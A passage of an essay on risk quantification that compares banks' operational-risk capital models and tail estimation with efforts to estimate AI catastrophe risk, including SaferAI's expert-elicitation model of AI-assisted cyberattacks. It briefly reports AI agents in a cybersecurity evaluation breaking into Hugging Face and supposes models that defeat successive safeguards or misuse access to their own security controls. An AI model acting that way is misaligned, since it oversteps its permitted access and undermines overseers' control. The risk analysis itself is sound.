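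For each cell, the bank then fitted a frequency distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of losses in a year. Most banks used the Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of losses per year, λ. The probability of exactly *n* losses is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!. If a cell averages ten losses a year, about 94% of years will have between 5 and 16 losses.

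The Poisson distribution assumes that one loss does not make another more likely. Ames and colleagues give the counterexample of careless mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis, which led to many lawsuits over the same practice. They also point out that in American stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a recession, regulators asked banks to link operational losses to unemployment and the stock market. The same banks' capital models treated those losses as independent.

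Banks then chose a severity distribution, which gives the probability that a single loss exceeds any given size. Common choices were the lognormal, Weibull and Pareto distributions, which all allow occasional losses far larger than the typical one. This was the most disputed choice in the model, because two of these distributions can fit a bank's ordinary losses about equally well and still give different probabilities for extreme ones.

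To simulate a year, the bank's computer then drew a number of losses from the frequency distribution, drew a size for each from the severity distribution, and added up the sizes. One simulated year might contain eight losses totalling $15 million, and another might contain twelve, including one of $300 million. The year's total is *S* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*N*</sub>, where the number of losses *N* and their sizes *X* are both random. The computer repeated this perhaps a million times for each cell.

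To get a figure for the whole bank, the modellers had to decide whether bad years in different cells tend to coincide. The default rule was to add up the 99.9% quantiles for each cell, which in effect assumes that every cell has its one-in-a-thousand-year loss in the same year. A bank could use a milder assumption if it convinced its supervisor that its correlation estimates were sound, including in periods of stress. It would then combine the simulated years across cells under that assumption and calculate capital from the bank-wide totals.

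Finally, the bank took the 99.9% quantile of its simulated annual losses, which is roughly the thousandth-worst year in a million. It could then subtract the expected losses it already covered from this figure. It could also claim a reduction of up to 20% for insurance, though Ames and colleagues knew of no US bank that had managed to do so by 2015.

### A shortcut that replaces the simulation

A simulation produces a number without showing which assumption is responsible for it. Böcker and Klüppelberg's *Operational VaR* derives a formula that gives nearly the same answer and shows which assumptions determine it. VaR, or value at risk, is the banking term for a quantile, such as the 99.9% quantile.

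The derivation starts from a property of heavy-tailed losses. For a very large amount *x*, the chance that a year's total exceeds *x* is close to the average number of losses multiplied by the chance that any one loss exceeds *x*:

P(*S* > *x*) ≈ λ × P(*X* > *x*)

A bank wants the amount that the total exceeds with probability 1 − α, where α is 0.999. Setting the left side equal to 1 − α and solving for *x* gives the single-loss approximation:

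capital ≈ *F*<sup>−1</sup>(1 − (1 − α)/λ)

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single loss is no larger than *x*, and *F*<sup>−1</sup> gives the loss size for a given probability. At ten losses a year, a bank has ten thousand losses in a thousand years, so the capital is roughly the loss size that only one loss in ten thousand exceeds.

Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above $1 million, and that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index ξ of 0.75. The tail index says how slowly the probability of very large losses falls, and a higher value means a heavier tail. Böcker and Klüppelberg cite estimates by Moscadelli, from the Basel Committee's loss data for 2001, that run from about 0.6 to 1.5, so 0.75 is not an extreme choice. For a loss of *x* million dollars, the Pareto distribution gives P(*X* > *x*) = *x*<sup>−1/ξ</sup>, and the formula becomes:

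capital ≈ $1 million × (λ/(1 − α))<sup>ξ</sup> = $1 million × (10/0.001)<sup>0.75</sup> = $1 million × 1,000 = $1 billion

The same distribution gives the sizes of less extreme losses:

| Size of a single loss | Share of losses that exceed it | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | 1 in 10 | Once a year |
| $32 million | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| $178 million | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100 years |
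| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 1,000 years |

The average loss is $4 million, so the bank loses $40 million in an average year and needs 25 times that, or $1 billion, in capital. Five years of records would contain about 50 losses, the largest typically around $25 million. The capital figure is forty times larger than that because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data, and a small error in ξ would change it greatly.

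The formula is an approximation because it ignores the rest of the year's losses, which add about $40 million, or 4%, in this example. *Operational VAR meaningful means* (Böcker and Sprittulla, 2006) gives a more accurate version for cases like this one, where the average loss is finite. When Böcker and Klüppelberg compared the original formula with simulations, it worked best for the heaviest tails, which matter most here.

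The shortcut also shows how much the dependence assumption affects capital. For two cells like the one above, adding their separate requirements gives $2 billion. If their losses are independent, the bank can treat them as one cell with twenty losses a year, and the formula gives $1.68 billion. The bank can therefore hold 16% less capital if it persuades its supervisor that the two kinds of loss are independent.

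A longer period raises the 99.9% quantile more than bankers might expect. Under a common rule in finance, risk grows with the square root of time, so the ten-year quantile would be about 3.2 times the one-year figure. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that for Pareto losses the quantile grows with time to the power ξ, which here gives 5.6 times the one-year figure, or $5.6 billion.

Someone setting an AI risk threshold could use the first equation directly. For the example bank, the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year is about 1 in 21,500, which is ten times the chance that a single loss exceeds $10 billion. An AI developer would likewise need to know how often serious incidents happen and what share of them become catastrophes.

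### Why one loss decides the result

When losses are heavy-tailed, a very bad year is usually the result of one huge loss. If the example bank loses more than $1 billion in a year, by far the most likely reason is a single loss of more than $1 billion. That happens about once in 1,000 years, while two separate losses of more than $500 million in the same year happen about once in 315,000 years. With small, regular losses such as card fraud, a bad year comes from having many more of them than usual. Credit losses also tend to build up from many cases, because a recession causes thousands of borrowers to default together.

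Ames and colleagues conclude that operational risk capital in effect covers "the single worst case" rather than an accumulation of losses. For the same reason, the exact frequency distribution hardly matters at such high quantiles. The formula uses only the average number of losses, and even that has a limited effect. Halving it in the example reduces the capital by about 40%, to $595 million.

Peters and colleagues give a more realistic example of the same effect. A large bank has about 1,000 losses a year, of which 990 are moderate and ten come from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. The moderate losses account for nearly two-thirds of the bank's average annual loss of €769 million. Yet applying the single-loss formula to the other ten alone gives about €13.1 billion, close to the €14.6 billion they report for the 99.9% quantile of the bank's total annual loss.

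A bank could therefore prevent most of its smaller losses without changing its capital requirement much. Suppose the bank with the $1 billion requirement prevented every loss below $10 million. It would eliminate 95% of its losses above $1 million and cut its average yearly losses from $40 million to about $19 million, but its 99.9% quantile would fall by only about 2%. Capping each loss at $200 million would instead lower the quantile by roughly three-quarters, but a bank can rarely cap its operational losses in this way.

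## How much can sparse loss data say about rare disasters?

The invented bank's $1 billion capital requirement depended on a tail index of 0.75. A real bank has to estimate its tail index from a short record of losses. Ames and colleagues noted in 2015 that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data for estimating a loss expected once in a thousand years.

### A thousand-year loss from ten years of records

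Suppose the invented bank has ten years of records, with 100 losses above $1 million. For a Pareto distribution, the standard estimate of ξ is the average of ln(loss/$1 million) over those losses. The formulas in Larsen's *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes* (2015) imply that the standard error of this estimate (how far it typically lies from the truth) is about ξ/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses. With ξ = 0.75 and 100 losses, the standard error is about 0.075.

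A 95% interval for ξ then runs from about 0.60 to 0.90. Because ξ is an exponent in the capital formula, even this fairly narrow interval means the bank could need anywhere from roughly $260 million to $3.9 billion.

The same interval matters much less for losses of a size the bank has already seen:

| Size of loss exceeded, on average, once in | Low end (ξ = 0.603) | Central estimate (ξ = 0.75) | High end (ξ = 0.897) |
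|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $16 million | $32 million | $62 million |
| 100 years | $64 million | $178 million | $490 million |
| 1,000 years | $260 million | $1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 10,000 years | $1 billion | $5.6 billion | $31 billion |

For the ten-year loss, the high estimate is about four times the low one. That ratio roughly doubles with each further row.

A regulator setting a threshold for catastrophic risk would need the probability of a loss instead of a capital figure. The same data leave the capital figure uncertain by a factor of 15, but the probability is more uncertain. The bank's yearly chance of a single loss above $1 billion is 1 in 1,000 at the central estimate, with an interval from 1 in 9,400 to 1 in 220, a factor of 43. For a loss above $10 billion, the interval runs from 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 2,900, a factor of about 150.

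A single loss can also change the result substantially. The largest of the bank's 100 losses is typically around $40 million. If the bank deletes it and estimates again, required capital falls from $1 billion to about $750 million. If the bank instead adds a loss of $1 billion, the requirement rises to about $1.8 billion. Ames and colleagues point out that extreme observations, which statisticians often discard because they distort an estimate, may be the most informative ones in operational risk. They also note that a record loss tends to raise the modelled capital of many banks, even after those banks have fixed the weakness that caused it.

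Ames and colleagues give a disguised example from a large American bank, which fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of its losses. Fitting means finding the pair of parameters most likely to have produced the data, but a wide range of pairs fitted these losses about equally well. Pairs within that range implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Small changes in the data could move the estimate from one of these figures to another.

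Larsen, who worked at Deutsche Bank, measured the problem using real losses from the ORX consortium. He fitted a Pareto distribution to one set of losses and treated the fitted curve as the truth, which made the true capital figure €213 million. He then drew new samples from the curve and estimated capital from each, 40,000 times. With samples of 100 losses above €100,000, the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 70% too low to 269% too high. With 2,500 losses, they ranged from 22% too low to 29% too high.

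With 100 losses, the average estimate was 36% too high, yet slightly more than half of the estimates were too low. If many banks had used this method, a typical one would have held a little less capital than it needed, while a few would have held several times too much. Larsen also tried a more flexible four-parameter curve, which should fit almost any data. With 100 losses, its estimates ranged from 89% too low to 2,170% too high.

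These figures are optimistic because Larsen assumes the bank has already picked the right family of curves. He also mentions that local regulators had begun to ask for separate models for individual subsidiaries, which split the same losses into even smaller samples.

Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, calculated how many losses a bank would need on record to estimate the answer directly from its data, without the curve. For a lognormal distribution and ten losses a year, estimating the 99.9% quantile of the yearly loss to within 10% requires about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. Their formula gives about 2.2 million losses for the invented bank, whose loss distribution has a heavier tail.

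If the bank assumes a Pareto curve, about 20,000 losses are enough for the same accuracy, which is still 2,000 years of records. The bank needs fewer losses only because it assumes that losses nobody has ever seen follow the same curve as the ones in its database, and it can't confirm this from the database.

In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

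### Losses with no finite average

A tail index of 0.75 was a fairly optimistic assumption. In 2002 the Basel Committee collected data on more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, which Moscadelli analysed in *The modelling of operational risk* (2004). He pooled the banks' losses in each of the eight business lines and fitted a curve only to those above a high threshold. This method relies on a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. By this theorem, losses from most common distributions approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto, above a high enough threshold. Moscadelli found that generalised Pareto curves fitted the large losses well.

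It also gave very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that his tail indices ran from about 0.83 to 1.4, a somewhat narrower range than Böcker and Klüppelberg cite. Six of the eight were above 1, the point at which the average loss becomes infinite.

Even a simple calculation can have an infinite average. One example is dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. Half of the results are below 2, one in a thousand is above 1,000, and one in a million is above a million. Because large results become rarer only in proportion to their size, every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average, and these ranges continue without end. The average of any finite sample is still finite, but it tends to rise as the sample grows and never settles.

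Only two of Moscadelli's six estimates were above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so even with the records of 89 banks, he could not establish for most business lines whether the average loss was finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, name only three business lines with an infinite average. A single such line is enough to make the average infinite for the whole bank, so the exact number matters less than whether there are any.

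*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) describes the problems an infinite expected loss creates for risk management. A bank can't subtract it from the 99.9% quantile. Spreading risk can also increase the capital needed. Two independent cells with a tail index of 0.75 need 16% less capital together than separately, but with a tail index of 1.25 they need 19% more. Shevchenko and Peters note that the true total can exceed the sum of the separate requirements when tails are this heavy, so the AMA's default rule of adding them up was not always as cautious as it looked.

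The single-loss formula can also give implausibly large capital requirements. With ten losses a year above $1 million and a tail index of 1.25, it gives $100 billion. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan warned in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* that overly simple methods can produce figures like this.

Cirillo and Taleb reasonably object that a bank worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so its average loss must be finite. The estimated average is infinite only because the recorded losses are too far below the ceiling to reveal it. They provide a way to build the ceiling into the estimate, but the result then depends on the ceiling. With a tail index of 1.2, the average of the invented bank's losses above $1 million would be about $23 million with a ceiling of $10 billion and $36 million with a ceiling of $100 billion.

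A bank's maximum loss is known, because its shareholders can lose no more than their whole stake. Cirillo and Taleb explicitly exclude losses that spread from the bank to other people, but those are the losses that matter in an AI catastrophe. The upper limit on those losses is the world's population or wealth, which is little help with events that are far smaller but still catastrophic.

Some harms people fear from AI have tails at least as heavy as those of the banks' losses. The studies Chen and Wang collect put the tail index between about 1.4 and 1.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Pandemic deaths also have a tail index above 1. None of these figures describes harm caused by AI, but they are a reason to distrust any estimate of expected harm that projects the average of past incidents forward.

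### What pooling added, and what it distorted

Banks with too few losses of their own can pool their records. ORX, which collects loss data from its member banks, started work in 2002 and had 65 members by 2015, so its records covered up to about 850 years of banking in total. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found similar patterns of loss by event type at six large banks, which supports the idea that banks can learn from each other's records.

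Pooling helped most with moderately large losses, but a handful of events still dominated at the very top. In 2004, 23 American banks gave their regulators data on about 1.5 million losses worth $25.9 billion. In a breakdown of the losses above $10,000, reproduced by Shevchenko and Peters, improper business practices outside the eight standard business lines accounted for 0.4% of the losses but 67% of their total value. A bank estimating its worst year had to rely on perhaps 70 events a year at other firms, in a category that was by definition a mixture.

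Databases built from press reports also overrepresent large losses, because journalists are more likely to report them than small ones. Suppose that a loss 100 times larger is ten times as likely to be reported. A true tail index of 0.75 will then look like 1.2 in the press data, which implies an infinite average loss when the true average is finite. Modellers can correct for this if they know how the chance of a report rises with the size of the loss, but they have to estimate that relationship too.

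Loss records also err in the opposite direction. Shevchenko and Peters note that external databases usually omit the losses of companies that collapsed, which makes the worst outcomes look rarer than they are. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

A bank that borrows another bank's loss data also has to adjust for size. Suppose a bank one-tenth as large as the invented one wants to use its data. If the small bank assumes that it has one-tenth as many losses of the same sizes, the formula gives $178 million in capital. If it assumes the same number of losses, each one-tenth as large, the formula gives $100 million. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the truth is probably a mixture that varies with the type of loss. A small bank may well have fewer rogue traders, for example, but the losses each one causes need not be smaller.

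Even a bank's own records are useful only if its future resembles its past. Curti and Migueis, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested this in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016). They found that past losses helped predict how bad a bank's later extreme losses would be, and that the number of past losses was especially informative. They later suggested that past losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk.

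This finding is more encouraging about sparse data than most of the research above, because a count of ordinary losses is much more stable than an estimate of ξ and can show which banks are more dangerous than others. But the count can't establish the absolute chance of a disaster. One bank would be twice as risky as another if their yearly chances were 2% and 1%, or if they were 0.002% and 0.001%.

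### When the disaster has never happened

Banks had at least some large losses to work with. Nobody has yet recorded an AI catastrophe on the scale OpenAI's framework describes, so there is no data for fitting the tail of a loss distribution, although the absence of such events still gives some information about how likely they are.

Suppose catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *N* years is *e*<sup>−*rN*</sup>, which is 5% when *r* is about 3/*N* and lower when *r* is higher. After *N* years without a catastrophe, statisticians therefore use 3/*N* as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

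To show in this way that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need about 30,000 event-free years. One catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years. The public has used chatbots widely for about four years, and four event-free years rule out only rates above 0.75 a year. Few people believe the rate is anywhere near that high, but they base that belief on something other than the length of the record.

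The bound is inversely proportional to the number of observations, and more sophisticated statistics don't help much. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) reaches a related limit for Pareto models with a finite average. With *N* observed losses, one cannot in general reliably estimate expected shortfall (the average loss beyond a given quantile) for probabilities below some constant divided by *N*.

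A developer could supply the 30,000 years by running 30,000 copies of a model for one year, but only for faults that strike each copy separately. The copies share the same weights, and so the same hidden flaws. If a flaw shows only when a model gets a rare opportunity, such as access to its own security controls, a year of 30,000 copies answering customer emails contains almost no relevant experience.

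The years also have to be comparable. Banks had this problem to a mild degree, since a bank that went back further to find more losses included losses from businesses it had since sold or from before it replaced its controls. Frontier models change far faster, and a developer may replace its best model several times in one year. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus on risk to the pace of technological change.

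An event-free record is weaker evidence about today's risk if the risk has been growing. Suppose the yearly rate of catastrophe doubles each year as models become more capable. If the rate is *r* this year, it was *r*/2 last year and *r*/4 the year before, and the whole past adds up to no more than 2*r*. Even an infinitely long event-free record is then equivalent to only two years at today's rate, and the upper bound never falls below 1.5 catastrophes a year. With growth of 10% a year, the entire past is equivalent to at most 11 years at today's rate, and the bound is at least 0.27. If safeguards have instead improved faster than the danger has grown, past years were riskier than this one and the record is stronger evidence. We can't tell from the record which of these is happening.

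METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models lacked the necessary abilities. If so, a clean record from those models is weak evidence about their successors.

### What AI has in place of loss data

AI has several sources of evidence, and each bears on a different part of the chance of a catastrophe.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm, largely from the press. They can show developers kinds of failure they hadn't considered. But they can't be used to calculate how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, and few entries record how many people were using the system at the time. If the number of entries doubles, the cause may be more dangerous AI, wider use or more press coverage.

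Mandatory reports could provide better data, for the same reason that ORX improved on newspaper clippings. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. If every developer reports every qualifying incident and discloses how much its models were used, a regulator could estimate how often such incidents occur and compare companies. If AI resembles banking in the way Curti and Migueis describe, a developer with many small incidents would deserve closer attention.

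From 2027, however, the California office must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, which may make large incidents as hard to interpret as the anonymous losses in ORX. Companies also make the initial decision about what counts as an incident, so a careful company that searches thoroughly for problems may appear worse than a careless one.

Near misses are events that could have become much worse. In July 2026, according to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An event like this proves, more convincingly than modelling could, that a certain kind of failure is possible. It can also show that a safeguard has failed when everyone had assumed it was working.

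Counting near misses does not solve the problem of having too few years of data. Suppose there are 50 near misses in five years and none becomes a catastrophe. The rate of near misses is ten a year, and the rule of three puts the share that become catastrophes below 3/50, or 6%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.6 catastrophes a year. Five event-free years give the same bound, 3/5, without any near-miss data, because the number of near misses cancels out.

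To learn more, investigators have to establish how close each near miss came to disaster, for example by recording which safeguards failed and which held. If a safeguard fails in one near miss out of 20, they can estimate its failure rate from the data. Multiplying several such rates gives a small probability that all the safeguards fail, but this is valid only if they fail independently, and a model that can defeat one may be better than average at defeating the next.

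Controlled experiments can provide evidence about risk before any incidents occur. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

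This kind of trial measures uplift directly, and random assignment means the groups differ only by chance and by access to the models. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a meaningful effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, and an increase of 6 points would nearly double the novices' success rate. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 5% to 10%.

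The result also covers novices rather than trained biologists, and it covers models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Like a capability threshold, it does not measure how many people want to cause harm.

Automated tests can produce large samples quickly. A developer can send a model 30,000 forbidden requests in a day, and if the model refuses them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Banks never achieved that precision in estimating their capital. However, the result applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker can look for other kinds.

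## Can scenarios and expert judgement replace missing data?

Banks asked experts to estimate the losses missing from their records, and AI researchers now do the same for harms that have not happened yet. A bank might ask its managers how often a rogue trader could lose $500 million. An AI researcher might ask a security specialist how many more companies a criminal group could break into with help from a certain model. Both must then turn the answers into numbers for a calculation, and how they do this can matter as much as the answers.

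### How banks ran scenario workshops

In a typical workshop, a bank's risk team brought together people who knew part of the business well, such as managers, lawyers and technology staff. They looked at past losses at the bank and at other firms, and chose a few events that could plausibly cost the bank a great deal. They estimated how often each event might happen and how much it would cost, and someone from outside the business questioned their reasoning.

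Expert judgement produced estimates such as "once in 50 years, $500 million". According to *Scenario analysis modelling*, a book chapter on capital models, a bank has no other source for this kind of information about its own rare, costly events, and must translate it into a probability distribution before using it in a capital model.

The experts' statement is hard to translate because it is ambiguous. If $500 million is the smallest loss they had in mind, the bank should expect a loss of at least that size once in 50 years. If it is the typical loss, half of these events cost less, so losses above $500 million happen only once in 100 years.

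One frequency and one amount also can't determine a curve, so the bank needs at least one more estimate. Suppose the experts add that a loss above $1.5 billion happens once in 200 years. A Pareto curve through both points has a tail index of 0.79 and puts the one-in-a-thousand-year loss at $5.4 billion. If they had said $1 billion, the tail index would be 0.5 and the loss $2.2 billion. Changing this one estimate can more than halve the capital requirement, and no expert has 200 years of experience to base it on.

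Workshops are also prone to well-known biases. People who hear a figure early in a discussion tend to stay close to it (anchoring), and they overrate events that come easily to mind, such as a recent scandal at a rival bank (availability). A manager whose business has to pay for extra capital has a reason to give a low estimate. When these biases push everyone in the same direction, averaging the answers does not remove them.

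Supervisors knew that banks' methods varied. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, used data from 2008 in *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* to update an earlier survey of how banks built their models. When the Basel Committee issued guidelines for these models in June 2011, it still expected practice to converge over time on "a narrower band". Dutta and Babbel (2014), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, called banks' use of scenarios "arbitrary and often inaccurate".

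### One answer, six capital requirements

It is easy to see why they thought so. The invented bank from the previous sections has ten years of records with 100 losses above $1 million, a tail index of 0.75 and a capital requirement of $1 billion. Suppose its managers now estimate that a loss of $500 million or more will happen once in 50 years. The bank could use this answer in several ways:

| What the bank does with the managers' answer | Capital requirement |
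|---|---|
| Ignores it | $1 billion |
| Adds a separate event that happens once in 50 years and always costs $500 million | Just over $1 billion |
| Adds one-fifth of a $500 million loss to its ten-year record | $1.1 billion |
| Adds one whole $500 million loss to its record | $1.7 billion |
| Raises the chance of every loss above $500 million by the same factor, to match the answer | $4.7 billion |
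| Raises the tail index until the whole curve matches the answer | $10 billion |

The third method uses one-fifth of a loss because an event that happens once in 50 years should occur, on average, 0.2 times in ten years. Adding a whole loss is hard to defend because it treats the event as five times as frequent as the managers said. The last method raises the tail index to exactly 1, which makes the average loss infinite. Every method except adding the whole loss has some justification, and the highest requirement is ten times the lowest.

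Dutta and Babbel propose a way to combine scenarios with past losses and to measure how much each scenario changes total capital. They use a "change of measure", which keeps the same possible outcomes but gives them different probabilities. The bank's own curve predicts a loss above $500 million about once in 400 years, and the managers judged such a loss to be eight times as likely. The fifth method in the table is a simple change of measure that multiplies the probability of every loss above $500 million by eight and leaves the probabilities of smaller losses almost unchanged.

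The factor is useful as a test. If it is close to 1, the scenario adds little to the data. If it is 8, the bank should ask the managers for their reasons. If it is 500, either the managers or the curve must be badly wrong.

But the test can't establish whether the managers are right. Even if they are, a ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no loss of $500 million or more. Their answer conflicts only with the curve, which the bank fitted mostly to much smaller losses. Given the uncertainty in the tail index, the curve is consistent with a loss that large occurring anywhere from once in 100 years to once in 3,000 years. The managers' answer is not far outside that range.

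### How SaferAI models an AI-assisted cyberattack

AI developers have no curve to compare with their experts' answers. SaferAI has developed a method for breaking a harm into small steps and asking experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages. The aim is to show, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year with 90% confidence. A regulator could compare such an estimate with a risk threshold.

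The first step is to choose a set of scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues define each cyberattack scenario by its attacker, target and method. They narrowed the 560 possible combinations down to nine, ranging from an amateur who alters the bank details on an invoice to a leading state that steals missile designs. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past and that AI would probably make easier. They acknowledge that a completely new kind of attack would need a different approach.

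They then divide each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The model splits the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The steps include getting into a network, gaining an administrator's powers and moving to other machines. In the model, the attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is estimated by multiplying the steps' chances together.

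The third stage is a baseline, an estimate of the damage without useful help from AI. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Barrett and colleagues estimate each factor from police reports, industry surveys and news stories:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
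|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values for all nine uncertain steps gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million including ransoms, so the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

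Some of these inputs are rough guesses. The researchers arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the remaining groups both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. They say the evidence on the share that both steal and encrypt data is unclear.

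They checked the result against outside data. The baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the wider ransomware business earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This makes the baseline more credible, but the check uses the same guesses about how many criminals there are and can't test the estimates of what AI adds.

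### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

The fourth stage links the factors to something a developer can measure. Barrett and colleagues used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix 40 real security flaws. They matched each factor that AI might change to one of the two.

Some of the links to benchmarks are weak. The researchers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they admit that both benchmarks probably have little to do with how much a victim pays. Neither benchmark tests how well a model writes a deceptive email.

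Benchmarks also can't measure further progress once a model solves every task, and the researchers then need new benchmarks and new expert estimates. The best Cybench score in the study was about 60%, by a 2025 model, and the best BountyBench score was 12.5%. Astra, the model that crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, may well be capable of harder tasks than any the experts considered.

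In the fifth stage, experts estimate each factor for models of different abilities. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Barrett and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the small-company ransomware scenario, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability.

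The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They answered alone at first, so that nobody could anchor on a colleague's figure. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and answered alone again. This is clearly better than a workshop that settles on one figure, but it will not correct a mistaken belief that all nine experts share.

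Even careful experts made some odd estimates. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline for the same factor, which would mean that AI made the criminals less effective. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and their supporting reasons. The expert disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than an honest mistake that most specialists would also make.

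One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Barrett and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

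### What the cyber study estimated

In the last stage, the researchers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how each factor depends on others. The benchmark scores affect the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance of completing each step and the damage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of yearly damage figures.

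For the ransomware scenario, Barrett and colleagues report these figures from 100,000 draws with the simulated experts:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

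Better AI roughly doubles the most likely figure, but the high estimate for the 2025 models alone is about 200 times the low one. The human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Their results also had a heavier tail.

In two other scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts estimated that the 2025 models would reduce the damage, saying that unreliable AI tools would hinder the attackers. Barrett and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. The simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some high values and lowered the average. A developer who took the result at face value might conclude that releasing the model would make the world safer, when part of the effect comes from how the language model estimates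 ranges. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions.

The ranges describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage, not how much damage might vary from year to year. An average of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year, or nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth. Both cases have the same average, but only the second would worry someone setting a limit on catastrophe.

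A bank's loss distribution does separate these cases, and most of the problems in the previous section came from estimating its tail. SaferAI's method mostly avoids the tail. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the researchers fit a curve with a fixed upper end to each expert's range. This rules out absurd results, such as an attack that costs more than the world's wealth, but it also rules out any loss much larger than the expert imagined. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when extreme losses are relatively common, and recommend modelling the tail separately. That would bring back many of the banks' problems, and there is less data on AI risk than on bank losses.

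### How errors multiply

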